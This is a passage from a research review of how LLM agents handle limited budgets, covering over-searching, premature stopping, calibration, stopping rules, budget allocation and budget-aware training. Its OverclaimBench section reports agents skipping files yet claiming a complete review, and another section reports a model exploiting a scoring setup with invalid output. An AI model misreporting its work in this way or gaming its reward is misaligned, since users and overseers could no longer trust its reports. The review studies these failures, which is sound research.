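| Qwen3-235B | 33% (33%) | 31% (35%) | 20% (7%) | 56% |

The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In the warehouse, a model that called every target unreachable would score 67%, more than any of the five models did, though it would be wrong about every reachable target. On Sokoban, Qwen3-235B failed 93% of the time and could have scored over 90% by always predicting failure, but it scored 20%. In the search runs, most models had little chance to spot a failure, because all except Qwen finished in fewer than four turns on average.

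The models' ranges for remaining resource use were poor as well. The share containing the actual value varied from 0% for Qwen on the search questions to 50% for Gemini in the warehouse. In all 20 pairings of model and environment, ranges that were too low outnumbered ranges that were too high at every stage of the run. Within an environment, weaker models gave more optimistic ranges. Lin and colleagues also compared the warehouse estimates with a simple projection that assumes each future turn will use the average amount used in past turns. The models' estimates were usually better than the projection for storage space, but often not for money.

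On runs that ended in failure, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their verdicts changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of these verdicts look wrong only in hindsight, because a run with a 70% chance of success can still fail, and calling it feasible is correct until something goes wrong. Hindsight can't explain Qwen's optimistic verdicts on Sokoban, where it hardly ever succeeded. A verdict of "impossible" was still informative, since the models gave it on only 2% to 7% of the turns in successful runs.

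Lin and colleagues report a weak correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget estimation, but they say in one place that it refers to the accuracy of the ranges and in another that it refers to the feasibility verdicts. Across the 15 pairings with a published success rate, task success has a correlation of about 0.45 with each measure, which could still be chance with so few pairings. An agent's success at a task is therefore at best a rough guide to whether it can tell when a run has gone wrong.

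### Searching on after useless results

*BAGEN* measures what agents recognise but not whether they act on it. In October, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) recorded both in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave seven agents a budget of eight actions and a tool that searched ten paragraphs, then asked questions that required facts from two paragraphs. In some conditions the tool returned only paragraphs that belonged to other questions. In others it recovered after one, two or three bad results, so quitting after the first could also be a mistake.

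After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful or useless. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of the models also recognised a relevant paragraph at least 77% of the time, so they weren't calling everything useless.

The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right, so it had been searching for answers it could already have given from memory.

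Overoptimism doesn't explain well why the models continue too long. The three smallest models also estimated their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. At 595 decision points, Llama-3.1-8B rated answering as more likely to succeed, but it answered at only 32 of them. An agent that behaves this way would continue too long even if its estimates were perfect.

The basic prompt had not mentioned the limit of eight actions, or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing might have seemed harmless. Zhang and colleagues therefore added both facts and a countdown to the prompt. The three smallest models answered more often, but when the tool was failing, 51% to 79% of their answers came on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the models did not answer until the sixteenth action, made about twice as many calls and were no more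 accurate.

When calls carry no penalty, waiting until the last action loses nothing. But the small models still waited when each call deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned one point. Haiku 4.5 responded to the same penalty by answering almost every question, regardless of what it had found.

To see what made agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step. The four open models stopped 2 to 11 percentage points less often when every result so far had been useless than when at least one had been useful. This is the opposite of what we would expect if useless results pushed agents towards stopping. Some of the difference is sensible, because an agent with a useful result has something to base an answer on. But in an analysis that allowed for this, each further useless result still slightly lowered the small models' chance of answering.

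Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. It still used up its budget on 45% of the questions that, in a separate run, had triggered a limit forcing the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. The limit raised Sonnet 5's success with a permanently failing tool from 40% to 51%, which is good evidence that the extra searching was a mistake. However, the failures were artificial, and unrelated paragraphs are easy to recognise. When the tool returned paragraphs on the right topic but without the answer, the agents judged them less accurately, though they still answered on at most 23% of questions after five useless results.

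*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) finds a similar pattern in longer research tasks but explains it more charitably. Between 77% and 94% of search episodes added no new evidence. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were twice as long as correct ones, although both had found most of their useful evidence by about the same point. The paper calls the extra searching "rational continuation under failed retrieval", because the agent keeps looking for an answer it doesn't have. On one question, Kimi K2.6 made 90 searches, changed its guess 54 times and ran out of budget.

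But the paper also concludes that these agents' queries could not have found the answer at any budget. Under the stopping rule, an agent without an answer should continue only if it has a new kind of query with a reasonable chance of working. Otherwise, it should spend the budget elsewhere.

### Settling too soon

An agent can also stop looking for alternatives while it has plenty of budget left. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with three search games, each with tempting but inferior solutions.

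In HillSearch, the model searches for the highest point of a hidden curve by querying its height at one position at a time. The curve has one tall, narrow peak and seven low ones. In TreeSearch, the model uncovers rewards along branching paths. Some paths give high rewards at first and then level off, while others start low and end much higher. In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 true-or-false variables and receives a count of how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of those are copies of one condition that depends on only four of the variables, so changing the other eleven reveals nothing about it.

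The researchers compared the models with simple programs. For HillSearch, the program spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point it has found. For TreeSearch, it picks the next node at random but favours those that follow a high reward. For MaxSatSearch, it tries random settings with half of its budget and then changes one variable at a time. With 48 queries, it tries 24 random settings, which gives it a 79% chance of meeting the repeated condition at least once.

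The table shows the average best reward found with 48 queries, as a share of the maximum.

| | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

In one failed HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B explored for six queries and spent the other 42 near low peaks. A larger budget helped GPT-5 in TreeSearch, where its score rose from 0.58 with 36 queries to 0.77 with 60, but not in HillSearch, where it scored lower with 48 queries than with 36.

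Splitting the budget shows more clearly that the models used their queries badly. When the researchers replaced one TreeSearch run of 48 queries with four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.94. A single run could have made all the same queries and reached the higher score. On MaxSatSearch, however, splitting the budget lowered GPT-5's score slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

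GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance, although GPT-5 mini did worse on all three games with more reasoning. The researchers designed both the traps and the programs that avoid them, so the size of the gap doesn't predict how often agents settle too soon in ordinary work.

Newer models did much better in a different setting. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in April on grid maps where an agent had to find hidden objectives and complete them in the right order. They counted moves that no reasonable strategy would produce, such as walking in circles. They classed a wasted move as an exploration error if the agent still had something to find, an exploitation error if it already knew where to go, and both if either exploring or exploiting would have helped.

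Exploration errors, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 95% of the variation in success between models, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. The link between exploration errors and success is partly built in, because an agent can't complete an objective it hasn't found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time.

Some apparent reluctance to explore may be poor memory. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an organised record of what it had seen, its success rate rose from 63% to 93%. JafariRaviz and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-7B's scores by replacing its full history with periodic summaries that also identified unexplored areas. But the maps had no attractive dead ends, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model would leave a modest reward to look for a better one.

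Agents can also settle on a collaborator too soon. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes agents that could delegate work to either of two peers over 50 rounds. They usually chose one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one.

### Stopping before the work is done

The models in the search games used every query, but agents that review files often stop with budget left. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, includes only jobs whose files fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it. In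 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent still left at least one file unread.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and they compared how many the agents missed with what the agents claimed about their coverage.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
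| Left files unread but claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. Claude Fable 5 covered every file most often, in 47 of its 100 runs, while Grok-4.6 and GPT-5.6-terra did so in only 18. Even in the runs that covered every file, the agent read less than half of the lines about 18% of the time.

The agents would probably have reported more defects if they had read more. They reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they hadn't. Whether they stopped too early in the strict sense depends on the value of the tokens, which Smyth and colleagues didn't specify. Reading a sample of the files might suit a user who wants a quick check, but not one who has been told that the review is complete.

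The 67.9% rate comes from jobs that the researchers made demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so it isn't typical of reviews. They developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus. They suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that look complete, since a grader who sees only the report can't tell whether the agent read the files.

Newer models also seem to stop early in real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had summarised an earlier round, in which the leading models averaged 65%. In the November research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, though Hong did not measure how much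 a second attempt would have added. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which may be why they did not try again.

### How one agent can make both errors

Claude Sonnet 5 made both errors. When its search tool was failing, it often continued until its budget ran out, but in OverclaimBench it left files unread in 75 of 100 reviews and claimed in 48 of them to have covered everything. A general tendency to persist or to quit can't explain both results, but differences between the tasks might.

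One difference is whether the work produces something that looks finished. An agent whose search fails has nothing to hand in, so it has no obvious moment to stop, while an agent reviewing files can produce a presentable report however little it has read. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, finished patches similarly raised confidence even when the patches were wrong.

Feedback also affects when an agent stops. A failed test produces an error message that suggests another repair, which can keep an agent on one problem long after it should have moved on. An agent gets no such message about a file it hasn't read, so it has to remember that the file exists, or check a list, to know that work remains.

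Visible progress can cause both errors in a single decision. In TreeSearch, when a path gives good results at first, the model follows it to its end, so it stays too long on that path and gives up too early on the others.

How long an agent stays with an option also depends on the alternatives it has in view. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) had five models choose which candidates to measure in a simulated laboratory with noisy readings. Three spent most of their budget re-testing candidates, while one relied too readily on single readings in one of the simulations. The models that re-tested too much had run short of new candidates worth trying, and they re-tested less when the researchers gave them a list of untried ones.

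Changing a model's settings or prompt can make it stop too early instead of giving up too late. When a tool failed permanently, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 11% of Zhang and colleagues' questions without extended reasoning and on 97% with it. But when the tool recovered after two bad results, the model with extended reasoning answered 47% of questions before it saw a real result. Telling Qwen3-8B that it could answer from memory had a similar effect. Both changes made the models quit sooner without making them better at distinguishing a permanently failing tool from one about to recover.

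Many agents in *R³-Bench* quit after partial progress without submitting anything, so the appearance of finished work can't explain every early stop. Researchers could test its effect by giving file-review agents a running list of unread files and searching agents a plausible draft answer partway through. If agents stop when the work looks finished, the list should make the reviews longer and the draft should make the searches shorter, even if the draft is wrong.

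## What makes agents allocate better

An agent can waste its budget because it lacks information about how much is left, misjudges its chances of success, or fails to act on correct estimates. A developer can show the agent its budget, correct its estimates, set a rule for when to stop or switch tasks, or have another program divide the budget. In autumn 2026, two groups also trained small agents to work within a stated budget.

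### Showing the agent its budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Budget Tracker, which adds a few lines to an agent's context after every tool result. The lines give the number of searches and page visits used and remaining, with an instruction to make the best use of what remains. The tracker also provides advice at the start on how to search with a large or small budget.

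The tests covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on three sets of hard search questions, with up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine pairings of model and question set.

The tracker's main effect was to make the agent search more before it settled on an answer. With a limit of ten calls per tool, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the BrowseComp questions from 10.3% to 12.8%, and the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question. Without the tracker but with 100 searches allowed, the agent used only 14 on average and answered 12.6% correctly at 9.9 cents. Some of the tracker's effect may come from the advice and encouragement in the prompt rather than the budget numbers.

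Liu and colleagues then built a larger system, BATS, around the same display. The agent keeps a branching plan that records what it has tried. When it proposes an answer, a checking step marks each condition in the question as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. The system then accepts the answer, continues the current line of search, or switches to another, depending partly on the remaining budget. If it continues or switches, it replaces the old history with a short summary. After accepting an answer, it uses any leftover budget for new attempts, and a model picks the best answer.

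| Version (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Accuracy on BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 12.6% |
| With Budget Tracker | 14.6% |
| BATS, stopping at the first accepted answer | 18.7% |
| BATS, continuing until the budget runs out | 24.6% |

Nearly half of the total gain came from new attempts made after the system had already accepted an answer. Each question had its own budget, so these attempts took nothing from other questions. They might not be worth making under a shared budget.

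Showing smaller models their budget is not enough to keep them within it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told the open model Qwen3.5-9B its remaining token budget at every turn. Before further training, the model still exceeded its budget in more than half of its runs.

### Correcting the agent's estimates

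In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) calculated the relevant probabilities outside the agent and put them in its prompt. They first tested whether Qwen3-8B could use such probabilities in a game with a prize in one of three boxes. The model could guess a box immediately or check boxes first, but each check reduced the value of the prize. Its play matched the best strategy in 23% of games without the probabilities and 94% with them. When the researchers switched off its extended reasoning, it matched the best strategy in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities.

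The model then answered factual questions, either from memory or after one search. Searching cut the reward for a correct answer to between 10% and 65% of its full value. If searching halves the reward and the model is right 58% of the time after searching, it earns 29% of the full reward on average, so it should answer from memory only if its chance of being right is above 29%. A model that rates its chance at 85% when it is really 20% will skip a worthwhile search.

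To correct such errors, Ding and colleagues asked the model for its confidence on questions with known answers and fitted a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy. This correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. When the model received the corrected confidence for each new question, its choices became more sensitive to the penalty for searching, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. With 1,000 questions, chance could plausibly explain a difference that small.

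In a third task, the model had to load a data file whose format it could partly guess from the file's name. It could pay to test one feature of the format at a time or run its code immediately. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, always tested first, even when running the code was cheaper. A model trained with format probabilities from a small separate predictor changed its approach with the prices, but its reward was only slightly higher, at 0.268 compared with 0.259 for ordinary training.

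Researchers can also train the model itself to make better estimates. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge recorded Sokoban runs from *BAGEN*, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. Training on the examples alone raised its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. That doesn't prove it could tell successful runs from failed ones, because a model that always predicts the more common outcome can also be highly accurate.

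Estimating how much more budget a task would need was harder. After both training stages, 47% of the model's ranges contained the true value, up from 10.5%. Training on wider ranges raised this share above 90%, but the midpoints were then typically off by 170%. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed completely. The model either called every task impossible or exploited the scoring with invalid output.

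The training also transferred poorly. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their reward. These percentages compare scores on two different tasks, so a difference in difficulty could explain part of the drop. But the transferred models judged feasibility correctly only 41% to 50% of the time, which suggests they had learned little that applied beyond the original task.

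### Imposing a rule

Agents don't always act on their own judgments, as the searches with a failing tool showed. Lin and colleagues therefore tested a rule that ends a run the first time the model calls the task impossible. They applied it to finished runs, so they could see what happened without it.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | Estimates on successful runs that wrongly said "impossible" |
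|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 55% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 46% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 37% | 2.2% |

The rule ends a run at the first "impossible" verdict, even if the model would have answered differently on the next turn. It therefore saved tokens even though these models usually rated failing runs feasible until near the end. It also lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on the search questions, where runs were short. The savings figures don't deduct the tokens needed to ask for a verdict at every turn.

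The rule's value depends on whether the agent can use the saved tokens on other tasks. Suppose that without the rule, an agent makes 100 runs that each use the same number of tokens, and 60 succeed. The rule saves half the tokens on the 40 failed runs, enough for 20 more full runs, but stops three runs that would have succeeded. If more tasks are waiting, 20 further runs with a 57% success rate solve about 11 of them, for a net gain of eight. If no tasks are waiting, the agent saves money but solves three fewer tasks.

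Wang and colleagues tried rules for switching between tasks in *R³-Bench*. The first rule required the agent to attempt every problem briefly before taking a second action that used budget on any of them. A stricter version also barred the agent, once it had attempted every problem, from continuing to use budget to check an answer it hadn't changed. The table shows how many of six problems agents solved under strong pressure.

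| Model and subject | Agent's own choice | Cover every problem first | Also limit repeated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, code | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 |
| GLM-5.2, code | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 |
| Hy-3, code | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 |
| GLM-5.2, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 |
| Hy-3, mathematics | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, puzzles | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 |
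| GLM-5.2, puzzles | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Hy-3, puzzles | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The stricter version beat the agent's own choices in six of the nine rows. Both versions helped all three models with code, and the simpler one helped more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent learns which problems deserve more work by compiling and testing a program, while a brief look at a mathematics problem may use up budget and reveal little.

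The small budgets may also help explain the mixed results outside code. For six mathematics problems or puzzles, agents could take at most three actions that counted against the budget. They could therefore rarely have covered every problem with such actions, and the limit on repeated checks should seldom have applied. Some of the differences in those rows may come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

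### Letting another program divide the budget

CLEAR, Wan and colleagues' shadow-price method from June 2026, sets a token limit for every problem in a batch before work starts, instead of leaving that decision to the model that solves the problems.

A small network with 86 million parameters reads each problem and predicts how many tokens the solution will take. CLEAR treats this prediction, *τ*, as the point below which tokens are useless. Above it, the value of *t* tokens is

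*α*(*t* − *τ*) × e^(−*β*(*t* − *τ*)),

which rises from zero, peaks at 1/*β* tokens past the threshold and then declines. At a price of *λ* per token, the best limit is the point where one more token adds exactly *λ*:

*t* = *τ* + (1/*β*) × [1 − *W*(*λ*e/*α*)].

Here *W* is the Lambert function, the inverse of *w*e^*w*. At a price of zero, the formula gives each problem enough tokens to reach the peak. As the price rises, the limit shrinks towards the threshold. If the value at that limit is no more than the tokens' total price, the problem gets nothing. CLEAR starts with a trial price and adds up the limits. It raises the price if the total exceeds the budget, lowers it if not, and repeats until the total fits.

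Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 0.01, and three problems have predicted lengths of 100, 250 and 900 tokens. At a price of 0.2, any problem with a predicted length above about 280 tokens gets none, and each of the others gets about 78 more than its predicted length. The limits are 178, 328 and 0, or 506 tokens in total. Splitting 506 tokens evenly would give each problem about 169, enough to finish only the shortest.

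As the example shows, CLEAR mostly drops the longest problems and gives the others a fixed margin, because *α* and *β* are the same for every problem. A simpler version that allocates the budget to problems from shortest to longest until none is left does almost as well.

The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 problems of mixed difficulty. The oracle has access to the true length of each solution and the set of problems the model can solve.

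| Average tokens per problem | Even split | Shortest first | CLEAR | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.0% | 14.2% | 14.6% | 19.0% |
| 512 | 12.4% | 15.6% | 16.4% | 21.6% |
| 1,024 | 17.4% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
| 2,048 | 21.6% | 22.8% | 22.8% | 26.0% |

On a set of mostly easy problems, CLEAR beat an even split by 24 points at 256 tokens but did no better at 2,048. Once most solutions fit within an equal share, moving tokens between problems helps little. With the larger Qwen3-30B, CLEAR gained at most 2.4 points. At 4,096 tokens, it did slightly worse on all four sets of problems than a method that gave each problem tokens in proportion to its predicted length and abandoned none.

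The even split is also a weak baseline at small budgets, because it cuts every solution off at the same length and doesn't reuse the tokens that short solutions leave over. Returning those tokens to a common pool would probably narrow the gap.

CLEAR predicts how long a solution will be, but not whether it will be right. It can therefore allocate budget to a problem that the model answers briefly but always gets wrong, and abandon one that the model would have solved at length. Longer solutions are more often wrong in mathematics, but this link may be weaker elsewhere. For example, a bug that takes hours to reproduce may have an obvious fix.

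### Learning difficulty from early attempts

A program can estimate a task's difficulty from the first few attempts instead of predicting it from the description. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) samples several answers to every question, uses them to estimate the chance of solving each question in one attempt, and divides the remaining samples to maximise the expected number of questions with at least one correct answer. But a few samples are weak evidence, because a question with a 20% chance of success per attempt produces no correct answer in four samples 41% of the time. A program that only counted successes would often abandon such a question.

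In *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, Zuo and Zhu (2026) update the plan after each round of attempts. Their program makes a few attempts at each unsolved question, scores the answers, drops any question with a score above a threshold, and repeats until the budget runs out. It solved up to about 11 percentage points more of the mathematics and programming questions than a program that divided the budget evenly among them.

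The paper also proves that the number of attempts needed to solve every question grows roughly with the sum of 1/*p* over the questions, where *p* is the chance that one attempt solves a given question. Under an even split, it grows with the number of questions times the largest 1/*p*. For 100 questions with solve probabilities of 1%, 2%, and so on up to 100%, the sum is about 519 attempts, while an even split needs 10,000 attempts to give the hardest question a 63% chance of being solved. But the proof assumes that the checker is reliable, that no question is impossible, and that the budget is large enough to solve everything, which is rarely true for an agent that has to choose its tasks.

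The basic version of Zuo and Zhu's program comes close to rotating through the tasks, which is optimal when nothing distinguishes them beforehand. It beats an even split because it stops attempting questions once they are solved. To do better than rotation, a program needs information about which unsolved tasks are more promising. In Bae's experiments with language models, that information came from another model's results on the same problems. The improvement came from those records rather than from the rule for dividing attempts. In *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, Bae (2026) found that for programs that plan delivery routes, the gain depended on how much the problems varied in difficulty. Reallocating attempts helps little if all the tasks are equally hard.

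Sampling first is also impossible when the budget is very tight. An agent with six attempts for twelve issues can't try each one once to find out which are easy. It has to use evidence that takes less than a full attempt to gather, such as a quick look at the code or records from similar issues.

### Training the agent to keep to a budget

In *One Policy, Any Budget* (September 2026), Sun, Li and colleagues trained small models to answer questions with a limited number of searches. At first, the models saw how many searches they had left at every turn, and the limit fell gradually from five to one. The researchers then removed this count and told the models only their total limit.

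One training method rewarded correct answers and added a bonus for unused searches. The bonus was smaller on questions the model rarely answered correctly, which reduced the risk that it would learn to save searches at the expense of right answers. In a test with Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 37.5% with this adjustment, 35.4% with a full bonus on every question, and 34.8% with no bonus.

With five searches, the trained Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered an average of 43.1% of questions across seven question sets. The best other trained agent reached 40.3%, and BATS, which needs no training, reached 22.7% with the same model. On one set, accuracy kept rising slightly as the limit increased to eight searches, more than the model had in training.

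In October, Lamb and colleagues compared ways of rewarding Qwen3.5 models for working within limits on steps, tool calls or tokens. Most tasks involved writing code to operate simulated apps. One of the simplest rewards gave one point for success within the budget and nothing otherwise. Across eight experiments, agents trained with it succeeded within budget less often than those trained with the best reward at each budget level, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. A harsher reward, which deducted a point for any overspending, generally kept agents within budget more often, but their success rate was 6.0 points below the best. The researchers suggest that the penalty made agents hesitate near the limit.

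The arithmetic supports that explanation. An agent near its limit loses nothing by trying to finish if overspending scores zero. But if overspending is penalized by one point, the earlier rule for penalties applies, and the agent should stop unless it has more than a 50% chance of finishing in time.

Successful training led the agents to make more tool calls per step when they had fewer steps. With a limit of 10 steps, the better-trained 9B agents made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 under a limit of 32. The gains from training also carried over to unfamiliar apps and, without retraining, to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

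But neither experiment trained an agent to divide a budget among several tasks. Each task had its own limit. Lamb and colleagues' agents generally spent more on harder tasks, which could be a mistake under a shared budget. In *R³-Bench*, Wang and colleagues proposed training agents to decide when to switch tasks, but left this for future work.

### Outside control and the agent's own judgment

An outside program can compare every task in a batch, and it won't allow one more repair just because of the latest error message. Even a crude rule can help, as equal shares did in *TRIAGE*. But a program that sets limits in advance, as CLEAR does, can't use what the agent learns while working. If the agent finds after spending $1 that a supposedly hard bug is a one-line mistake, it should be able to keep going.

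The stopping rule in *BAGEN* combines the agent's judgment of the run with a program that acts on that judgment. The rule needs no training data. It works well if the agent judges accurately but fails to act on its judgments, and badly if the judgments are wrong. Calibrating the agent's confidence can correct the judgments, but this requires results from similar tasks, as does an outside predictor. CLEAR's predictor learned from more than 10,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and Wan and colleagues had to retrain it for code.

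A correction for overconfidence can also do harm if it stays in place after the model changes. In the earlier example with nine tasks and a penalty for failure, the overconfident agent estimated its chances at 95%, 70% and 40%, when they were actually 70%, 40% and 10%. Subtracting 25 percentage points from each estimate would correctly make it attempt only the three best tasks. But if a newer model gives accurate estimates and the developer keeps the old correction, the estimates for the best tasks fall to 45%. The agent then attempts nothing and misses out on the 1.2 points it could have expected to earn.

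Developers may not notice when an agent abandons tasks it could have solved, because nothing records how those tasks would have ended. Lin and colleagues could count the successes lost to their stopping rule only because they applied it to runs that had already finished. A developer can estimate this number in a live system by letting the agent finish a small random sample of the tasks it would otherwise drop.
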